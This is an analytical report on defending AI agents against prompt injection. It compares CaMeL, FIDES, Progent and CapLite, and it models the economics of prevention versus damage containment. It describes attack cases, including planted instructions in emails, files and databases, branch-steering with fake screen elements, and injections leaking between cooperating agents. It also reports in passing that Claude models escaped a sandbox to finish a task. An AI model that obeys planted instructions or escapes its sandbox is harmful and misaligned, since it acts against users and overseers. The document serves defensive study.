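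Restricting what a quarantined model can return helps when the next step depends on untrusted text. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The planning model can have a quarantined model read the emails and answer only yes or no, then use the answer to decide whether to continue. A policy can allow the calendar event after that, because a yes or no is too short to contain an instruction. An attacker could cause a false calendar entry but couldn't make the assistant forward the inbox.

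The planning model can also open a whole email. After that, everything in its context counts as untrusted, and the policies block consequential actions.

Labels for secrecy list the people who may read a value. When the agent combines two documents, only people allowed to read both may read the result:

**{Ann, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}**

A secrecy policy then lets the agent send the result only to Bob and Carol. Costa and colleagues note that this policy doesn't prevent an injection by itself, since planted text could still trigger the email. But it limits the damage, because the email can go only to people who were already allowed to read its contents.

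### What a fooled model can still do

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means the agent can take only actions allowed by a plan based on trusted information. Planted text may determine which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a new one. FIDES formally guarantees that, if labels and policies are correct, an agent can't copy a secret directly to someone who isn't allowed to read it. An outsider might still infer something about the secret from which tools the agent calls.

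Neither guarantee makes the data true. If a user asks for a summary of three emails, one of them can contain instructions for the quarantined model to produce an empty or false summary. Costa and colleagues say a stricter policy could require trusted content as well, but then the assistant couldn't send anyone a summary of a stranger's email.

A false value can also enter an action that the user requested. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes an agent whose label tracking was mathematically proved correct. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with his own payment request. The agent could do the task only by treating the file's contents as trusted, so its plan marked them that way and the attacker's payment passed the label checks. Without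 the option to mark the contents as trusted, the labels would have blocked both the attack and the payment the user wanted. CaMeL also failed to block this case in its original tests.

An agent that clicks and types has a further problem, because its planner has to write instructions for screens it can't see. If the plan is to click "Accept" when a cookie notice appears, an attacker can display a fake notice whose button does something else. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this attack branch steering. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes checking requests against an approved map of each website's operations, which can distinguish two actions on the same site. The paper doesn't resolve how to check the meaning of free text inside a permitted request.

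The guarantee can also disappear when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents correctly handled this instruction as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its instructions for the agent that sends messages. That agent treated everything in those instructions as coming from its user, so it wrote a new plan that included the attacker's email.

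Sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels fixed this. On a benchmark of multi-agent systems, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. The tests ran with CaMeL's policies switched off, so they measured only the protection from planning.

Errors in the tracking software can weaken the guarantee too. Garby and colleagues describe a plan that changes a variable only if an account balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when the plan changes it, so an unchanged variable still counts as public even though it reveals that the balance is high. The attacker doesn't write the plan and would need a user whose request happened to produce one like this.

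Coding agents are harder to protect because they often write free-form commands instead of calling a fixed set of tools. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's main principle to such an agent and found almost no effect on the attack success rate. The adaptation left out much of CaMeL, and the paper limits its conclusion to the adapted version.

### Writing the policies

A company has to set policies for which data is untrusted, which actions are consequential and what each tool may receive. The AgentDojo benchmark has 74 tools. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour needs an hour for each, the first set of policies costs $7,400, and the company has to revise it whenever a tool changes.

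Labelling data as trusted or untrusted is easier in a benchmark than in a deployed system. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company can't do the same because it doesn't know which fields future attacks will use. If it wrongly labels a field as trusted, the policies will let through whatever an attacker writes there.

A company might ask the agent's own model to write the policies. A system called Progent does this for each task. *NOMOS* (2026) found that Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks from 46.5 to 5.6 percent, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 16.7 percentage points. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested Progent on 15 open models, most of them small, and attacks got through on 14. Larger models didn't reliably write safer policies, and in two model families attacks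 succeeded more often as the models got bigger.

Their own design, CapLite, uses fixed rules to derive its policies from the tools' descriptions. The model must commit to every sending, paying or deleting action before it reads any data. Software then allows an action only if the recipient, amount or other deciding value appears in the user's request. Bob's address would fail this test, so CapLite would ask the user to confirm it. CapLite does not restrict the text of a message, so it does not solve the false-summary problem.

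*NOMOS* converts a company's written rules into checks on tool calls and looks for mistakes in them before the agent starts. The checks need no further calls to a model. Nikolaou and colleagues also check CaMeL's plans before they run. If a security team forbids disconnecting a computer from the network without approval, the researchers' software can reject a plan that lacks an approval step before any money is spent running it.

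### Tasks lost and tokens spent

Xu and colleagues give the broadest recent comparison of costs. The table shows averages over their 15 models, with 13,935 attacked runs for each defence.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

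CaMeL's drop in completed tasks costs far more than its extra tokens. At $3 per million tokens, the extra 65,700 tokens cost about 20 cents per run, and small models are usually much cheaper. If each uncompleted task costs $5 in staff time, the 34.5-percentage-point drop in task completion costs an average of $1.73 per run.

CaMeL did badly here partly because small models struggle to write its programs. With one model, 68 percent of runs ended without a working program. Stronger models have less trouble, but the policies lower their completion rates too. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2, which completed 67 percent of the tasks with the policies off and 37.5 percent with them on. There were only 16 different tasks, so both figures are uncertain, but a second model showed a similar drop.

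With the policies off, attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs across the two models, compared with none of 588 with them on. Planning before reading therefore stopped nearly all the attacks. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the user's task would never include. Against a fixed list of attacks, the policies added little protection and caused a large loss of useful work. An adaptive attacker would focus on the values a plan already uses, where the policies matter most.

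If a company gives its agent 10,000 such tasks a year and loses $5 on each uncompleted one, the drop with GPT-5.2 would cost it about $14,600 a year. If each successful attack costs $2,000, the policies would have to prevent more than seven a year to pay for themselves. The company could reduce the loss by applying strict policies only to payments and outgoing messages, or by letting staff approve blocked actions.

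FIDES shows that security policies limit agents more in some kinds of work than in others. In the 2025 tests with GPT-4o, an unprotected agent completed an average of 84 percent of tasks across AgentDojo's four environments. Adding policies to that agent stopped every attack that violated them but cut the average to 42 percent, and FIDES raised it to 50 percent by hiding untrusted text. Costa and colleagues found that the agent's next action depended on what it read in over 40 percent of banking and Slack tasks, compared with 5 percent of office tasks and 10 percent of travel tasks. An assistant that mostly forwards and summarises documents should therefore lose fewer tasks to these policies than one that follows instructions in invoices.

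Better models may recover some of the lost tasks. FIDES's advantage over the ordinary agent with policies was 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, a stronger model. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that their separate channels tended to reduce performance less as models became more capable, and only modestly for the strongest ones. In CapLite's tests, 43 percent of the failures on ordinary tasks happened because the model's plan left out a necessary action, which a better planner could fix. But no planner can remove the conflict in the file-payment task, where the user wants the agent to act on text that an attacker may have written.

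## When limiting damage is worth more than blocking attacks

Economists compared prevention with containment long before AI agents existed. In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, Ehrlich and Becker (1972) called spending that makes a loss less likely "self-protection" and spending that makes a loss smaller "self-insurance". A lock on a warehouse door is self-protection because it makes a burglary less likely, though it doesn't reduce the loss once burglars are inside. A sprinkler is self-insurance because it limits the damage after a fire starts. Buying an insurance policy is neither, since it only moves the loss to the insurer.

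### One company, two defences

Suppose attackers make 100,000 attempts a year on a company's agents. One in 1,000 succeeds and costs the company $20,000, so the company should expect 100 successes and a $2 million loss. It could switch to a model that attackers fool a tenth as often, which would leave ten successes and a $200,000 loss. Or it could tighten the agents' permissions so that no success costs more than $1,000, which would leave 100 successes and a loss of at most $100,000. But the tighter permissions would also stop the agents from doing work worth $500,000 a year, bringing the total loss to as much as $600,000. If the better model costs nothing extra, switching to it would save the company up to $400,000 a year more than tightening permissions.

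This ranking depends on the number of attempts. Each attempt costs the company an average of $2 with the better model and $1 with the cap, but with the cap the company loses the $500,000 of work even in a year without attacks.

**break-even attempts = extra fixed cost of containment ÷ extra saving per attempt**

The two defences cost the same at 500,000 attempts a year, and the cap is cheaper above that.

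### How much to spend on prevention

Improving an AI model usually costs money. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) asked how much a company should spend to make an attack less likely to succeed. In their model, an attack succeeds with probability v if the company spends nothing more on security, and with probability S(z, v) if it spends an additional z. L is the probability of an attack multiplied by the loss if it succeeds.

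**expected net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z**

The company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly a dollar. Gordon and Loeb assumed that each dollar helps less than the one before, and solved the problem for two families of formulas, in which α and β measure how productive the spending is:

**S = v/(αz + 1)^β**

**S = v^(αz + 1)**

In both families, the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss vL. For the example company, that limit is about $736,000.

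The best amount is often lower. In the first family with β = 1, if the first $500,000 halves the success rate, then spending $500,000 is best, and the total cost, including the remaining losses, is $1.5 million. Another $500,000 would cut the success rate only to a third of the original and raise the total to $1.67 million. A tenfold cut would cost $4.5 million, more than twice the loss it was meant to prevent. Tenfold improvements are therefore worth buying only at a much lower price, for example from a model developer that spreads the cost over all its customers.

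In the second family, very vulnerable systems are expensive to protect. If spending $100,000 cuts an attack's chance of success from 50 percent to 25 percent, it cuts a 90 percent chance only to 81 percent. Gordon and Loeb conclude that a company may do better to protect moderately vulnerable information and leave the most vulnerable unprotected. A company using AI agents can also limit the damage from an attack. Their model leaves out this option because it treats the loss as fixed.

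Gordon and Loeb didn't know whether the 37 percent limit held for every formula that fits their assumptions, and Willemson proved in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that it doesn't. He began with threats that a fixed sum removes completely, and found cases in which the best amount to spend is close to 50 percent of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition, it came close to 100 percent. If $1.9 million would eliminate a $2 million loss, and smaller sums helped only in proportion, the company should spend the $1.9 million. SQL injection resembles this case because parameterised queries remove it. Diminishing returns are a better assumption for prompt injection, but Willemson sees no reason to think that either of Gordon and Loeb's families of formulas describes a real system.

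Several other assumptions fit AI agents poorly. The model describes a single threat in a single period, so applying it to 100,000 attempts goes beyond the case it describes. It leaves out fixed costs, although a company may have to build a set of tests before seeing any benefit. It also holds the threat constant, so it ignores attackers who give up or try harder when the defence improves.

### When attackers try more often

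Suppose the number of attempts rises to a million a year. With the better model, attackers succeed 100 times and the company loses $2 million, as much as it lost before it had any defence. With the cap, attackers succeed 1,000 times, but the company loses $1 million, or $1.5 million including the lost work. The cap now saves the company $500,000 more than the better model does.

An attacker who wants as much money as possible has little reason to make up for lost income with more attempts. At $0.0001 each, another 900,000 would cost him only $90, but he would have made them already if each one earned more than it cost, and a lower success rate makes them less attractive. Trying harder in response to prevention makes more sense for someone who wants a particular company's files and will continue until he gets them. For other attackers, a tenfold rise in attempts is more likely to come from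 cheaper attacks or a larger number of useful agents, and either would increase attempts whichever defence the company had chosen.

Prevention can also drive attackers away. Böhme and Moore note in *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2010) that criminals who run botnets concentrate on the most irresponsible internet providers and move on only when a provider cleans up or shuts down. A company whose agents are harder to fool than other companies' agents may likewise face fewer attempted attacks, though not if the other companies use the same model.

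### Paying for both

Suppose the better model costs the company $300,000 a year in higher fees, testing and false alarms. The company could also choose a looser cap of $5,000, which would cost $100,000 in lost work.

| Defence | Cost of the defence | Total at 100,000 attempts | Total at 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $2 million | $20 million |
| Better model | $300,000 | $500,000 | $2.3 million |
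| $1,000 cap | $500,000 | $600,000 | $1.5 million |
| Better model and $1,000 cap | $800,000 | $810,000 | $900,000 |
| $5,000 cap | $100,000 | $600,000 | $5.1 million |
| Better model and $5,000 cap | $400,000 | $450,000 | $900,000 |

At the original volume, adding the better model to the $1,000 cap costs $300,000 and saves only $90,000, because it prevents 90 successful attacks that would each have cost $1,000. At a million attempts, it saves $900,000 and is well worth buying.

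The last two rows show that better prevention can make a looser limit workable. On its own, the $5,000 cap is dangerous because the loss grows to $5 million if attempts rise tenfold. Combined with the better model, it gives the lowest total at the original volume and ties for the lowest at the higher one. Containment can also save staff time, which reduces the cost of the limits. For example, Anthropic offers programmers a ready-made container for Claude Code so the agent can run unattended, without asking for approval of each action.

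Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the ranking of the better model and the $1,000 cap. Each row below changes one of them.

| Change | Cheaper at 100,000 attempts | Cheaper at 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Better model | Cap |
| The better model costs $450,000 | Cap | Cap |
| The cap costs $100,000 in lost work | Cap | Cap |
| The cap costs $1.5 million in lost work | Better model | Better model |
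| The better model cuts successes a hundredfold | Better model | Better model |
| The cap fails in one success out of 20 | Better model | Better model |

### Waiting to see where attackers strike

The example company knows its success rate, but most companies don't know which weakness attackers will use first. In Böhme and Moore's model, a defender faces 25 possible threats and can buy a separate defence against each. The attacker knows what every attack costs and uses the cheapest one still available, but only if it's profitable. The defender can only estimate those costs.

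Böhme and Moore compared the return on security spending for a defender who has to buy all defences at the start and for one who can add defences after seeing an attack. Return means the net gain as a share of that spending.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Buys once: defences | Buys once: return | Can add later: defences at the start | Can add later: rounds with an attack | Can add later: return |
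|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| Moderate | 12 | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| High | 0 | None | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| Very high | 0 | None | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

A moderately uncertain defender that can add defences later starts with fewer and suffers more attacks than one that can buy only once, but it earns a better return because it learns from the attacks where to spend. Some successful attacks may therefore be a side effect of a sensible strategy. If defences require a large initial investment, though, a moderately uncertain defender should buy more of them at the start. When uncertainty is high, a defender that can buy only once buys nothing.

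Fraud on British payment cards followed a similar pattern. After banks began requiring PINs, fraud in shops declined, but criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card. The banks had expected some of this, but not so quickly.

Waiting makes sense in the model partly because the defender loses $25,000 per attack, a small part of the $1 million asset. Containment therefore makes it cheaper to learn from attacks. A company that caps its losses at $1,000 can leave a doubtful permission open and close it after the first abuse, but a company that could lose everything in the first attack has to close it beforehand.

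The defender also needs time to respond. Surnow reports in *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that the time from the disclosure of a software vulnerability to its use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. She concludes that companies can no longer rely on releasing flawed products and repairing them later. Böhme and Moore's argument holds only where the first few losses are small or the repair is very quick.

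### Where containment works best

Containment is most valuable when attacks cost little to attempt and a limit rarely interferes with legitimate work. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so its software limits how much the worker can refund. Suppose such a company makes 200,000 refunds a year, 1 percent of them exceed the limit, and a supervisor spends $2.50 of paid time on each. The limit then costs $5,000 a year. If the $1,000 cap in the example also cost $5,000 a year, it would be worth more than a better model at the original volume, even if the model were free.

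The cap is also worth more when one flaw exposes many users. An injection that works on all 10,000 agents running the same model would cost $200 million at $20,000 each, or $10 million with the cap. A better model might make such injections ten times rarer, but a single one could still compromise all 10,000 agents at once. Gordon and Loeb didn't model correlated risks like this.

Limits on an agent's environment also reduce harm that no attacker caused. Anthropic includes careless users and misbehaving models among the risks it has to contain, and says Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task. Suppose the example company also has 50 accidents a year that cost $20,000 each. The cap would save another $950,000 a year, while a model that is better at ignoring planted text would save nothing on these accidents. Containment would then be worth more than blocking at the original attack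 volume too.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, Garg and Dev (2024) make a related argument for using several limits. If one employee's click on a phishing link can infect a whole company, the attacker needs only one mistake. But if the company checks every further request for access, the attacker has to succeed several times in a row, and the defender needs to stop him only once. If three limits each fail one time in ten and their failures are unrelated, all three will fail together one time in 1,000. However, a shared flaw or a stolen administrator's password can defeat all three at once. Garg and Dev also hypothesize, without a formal model, that AI will narrow the defender's advantage in such systems.

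### Where containment fails

Some losses cannot be made smaller after they happen. Cook and Graham pointed out that Ehrlich and Becker's theory covered goods that people can replace at a market price, and that irreplaceable goods had no similar theory. Once an attacker has published a patient's medical records, no refund or backup makes them private again. Denying the agent access to the records would still limit the damage, but an agent that helps doctors has to read them. If sending even one record does most of the harm, limiting how many the agent can send helps little, and the company has to prevent the attack or leave the task to people.

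Containment also sacrifices more value when an agent's usefulness depends on broad access. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because it judged that the model could do too much damage. It expects to release models of similar ability more broadly as safeguards improve and defenders strengthen critical systems. Until then, potential users go without the work the model could have done for them. At a million attempts, the example company should prefer the better model if the cap costs more than $1.3 million in lost work.

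A boundary that fails can be worse than an ordinary defence, because the company has given up useful work for protection it doesn't have. If the cap fails in a share f of successes, and those cost the original $20,000:

**average damage = (1 − f) × $1,000 + f × $20,000**

At a million attempts, the cap loses its advantage over the better model once f, the share of successful attacks in which the cap fails, exceeds about 4 percent. A single flaw could push f past that threshold. The first flaw in Claude Code's network filter lasted about five weeks. If attacks came at a steady rate, a cap that failed completely for five weeks of a year would fail in nearly 10 percent of successful attacks. Attackers who knew about the flaw would hurry to use it, so the real share could be much higher.

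### How quickly prevention is improving

The example's tenfold cut in successful attacks is realistic. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's test, in which attackers were ten times as likely to succeed within 15 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Claude Opus 5. He considers prevention impossible in general but says developers are getting much better at it in specific cases. If Anthropic's comparison is fair, a company can get a tenfold improvement by changing models. Switching might cost little extra, in which case the cap becomes cheaper only at around 500,000 attempts.

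Developers can also improve the safeguards around a model. Anthropic tested its Chrome browser agent against an attacker that combined many known techniques. Against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 8 percent of attacks succeeded. The old safeguards barely helped, lowering the rate to 7.6 percent, but improved ones lowered it to 1.4 percent without users giving up any access.

This progress is a good reason not to design every agent as if its model were easy to fool. A strict limit that made sense when one in 100 attacks succeeded may cost more than it saves when one in 10,000 does. The company should recalculate when it changes models, and tighten the limit again if the new one is cheaper. The GPT-5.6 family includes two less robust variants, Terra and Luna. Attackers succeeded against them within 15 attempts 30.4 and 43.9 percent of the time, respectively, though a damage cap works equally well with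 any model in the family.

Better models still need limits on the damage an attack can do, because companies tend to give them more access. If attacks succeed a tenth as often but the average successful attack does ten times the damage, the expected loss stays the same.

### Rare losses that the average hides

The $20,000 average in the example could come from similar losses or mostly from a rare disaster. If 999 of every 1,000 successful attacks cost $1,000 each and the other costs $19 million, the average is still almost exactly $20,000. With 100 successful attacks a year, the company has about a 10 percent chance of a $19 million loss each year, and it loses $100,000 in the other years. After five years without a $19 million loss, its managers could easily conclude that a successful attack costs $1,000 and that the cap is a waste of $500,000.

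The better model reduces the chance of the disaster to about 1 percent a year, but if attempts rise tenfold, the chance returns to 10 percent. The cap removes the $19 million loss as long as the boundary holds. For a company that would go bankrupt after losing $5 million, removing that loss may matter more than any difference in the averages. Gordon and Loeb exclude such cases by assuming that the loss isn't catastrophic and that the company cares only about averages.

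A more cautious company should generally spend more on limiting damage, but not necessarily more on prevention. Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984) proved this in a model of individual choice in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*. Limiting damage improves the worst outcome, whereas prevention makes it less likely but slightly worse, because if an attack still succeeds, the company loses $19 million as well as the $300,000 it spent on the better model.

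The company could buy insurance instead. Without other defences, a policy against the $19 million loss would cost at least $1.9 million a year, the insurer's average payout. With the better model, the average payout falls to $190,000, so prevention and insurance together would cost a little over $500,000, less than the cap at the original volume. But covering a loss reduces the gain from preventing it, as Healthcare Economist explains using Ehrlich and Becker's model, so the insurer would need to check that the company kept using the better model.

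Losses from cyberattacks vary enormously. Surnow reports that the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges paid hackers $19 million in 2026, while thieves took $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025. A 2017 data breach cost the credit company Equifax $221.5 million in the short term, $575 million to $700 million in legal settlements and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements. These cases show that a company can't safely estimate its worst loss from its usual ones. However, none of them came from prompt injection, and a few famous cases can't show how common such losses are.

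### When somebody else bears the damage

The calculations so far assume that the company pays for all the damage. If it pays for only a tenth and its customers bear the rest, its expected loss is $200,000. The better model would then save the company $180,000 but cost $300,000, so the company won't buy it, even though it would prevent $1.8 million in total losses. The company gains from the better model only if it bears more than a sixth of the damage. It gains from the $1,000 cap only if it bears more than about 26 percent, because the work lost to the cap costs more than the model, so shifting damage onto customers can discourage containment even more than prevention.

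Losses that fall on other people also affect what kind of containment a company buys. In *Secure or Insure?*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) ask why investment in security varies so much among internet users when the tools are widely available. Related work in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* treats protection as a public good and self-insurance as a private one. Keeping a computer out of a botnet reduces the spam that strangers receive, while backing up its files benefits only the owner. For the same reason, a company that ignores other people's losses has an incentive to back up its own database before it restricts where its agent can send customers' data.

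Model developers and the companies that deploy their models also have different incentives. Developers pay to train a more resistant model, while deployers lose some of the work a model could do when they tighten its permissions, so each would prefer the other to solve the problem.

Liability could change these incentives, but the law is unsettled. According to Surnow, the company that suffers an attack usually faces the lawsuits, as Equifax and Change Healthcare did. SolarWinds escaped liability for a 2020 attack that spread through its software, and it's unclear whether AI providers are responsible for what their models do. Surnow thinks governments should decide whether to hold software makers liable for insecure products, as they do car makers for unsafe vehicles. For agents, a court would also have to decide how much of the harm to attribute to the model following a planted instruction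 and how much to the company letting it reach the data.

### What an evaluation should report

A success rate alone isn't enough to choose between defences. An evaluation should give a company five measurements.

| Measure | What to report |
|---|---|
| Success by attempts | The share of scenarios that adaptive attackers break within 1, 10 and 100 attempts, with outside limits switched off |
| Cost per success | The attacker's total spending, including on targets that held, divided by the number of successes |
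| Damage given success | The typical and the largest damage, who bears it, and how often the boundary fails |
| Time to recovery | The time from the first harmful action to its discovery, and from discovery to a clean system |
| Utility cost | Ordinary tasks completed, delays and staff time, with the defence on and off |

Testers can measure the damage without waiting for an injection to succeed, by replacing the model's output with an attacker's commands and seeing how far those commands get. If one injection in 1,000 succeeds, observing 100 successes would normally take about 100,000 attempts, but this method takes 100 runs. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, about 70 independent runs without a boundary failure would rule out the 4 percent failure rate that reverses the ranking at a million attempts. The runs have to try different routes, because repeating a blocked command only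 produces the same result.

Time to recovery matters because damage often grows until someone notices it. If a hijacked agent costs the company $1,000 a day and nobody notices for 20 days, the loss is $20,000. Stopping the attack within a day would limit the loss to $1,000, as the cap does, possibly with much less lost work. Anthropic warns that an injection stored in an agent's memory or working files can load again at the start of every session, so restarting the agent may not be enough. Testers should check that the agent behaves normally after the repair.

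Companies need to estimate utility cost as carefully as the attack success rate. At the original volume, the better model costs the example company $500,000 in total. If the work lost to the cap is worth anywhere between $200,000 and $800,000, the cap's total cost is between $300,000 and $900,000. Because that range includes $500,000, the company wouldn't know which defence to buy, even if it had measured its success rate to a tenth of a percent.
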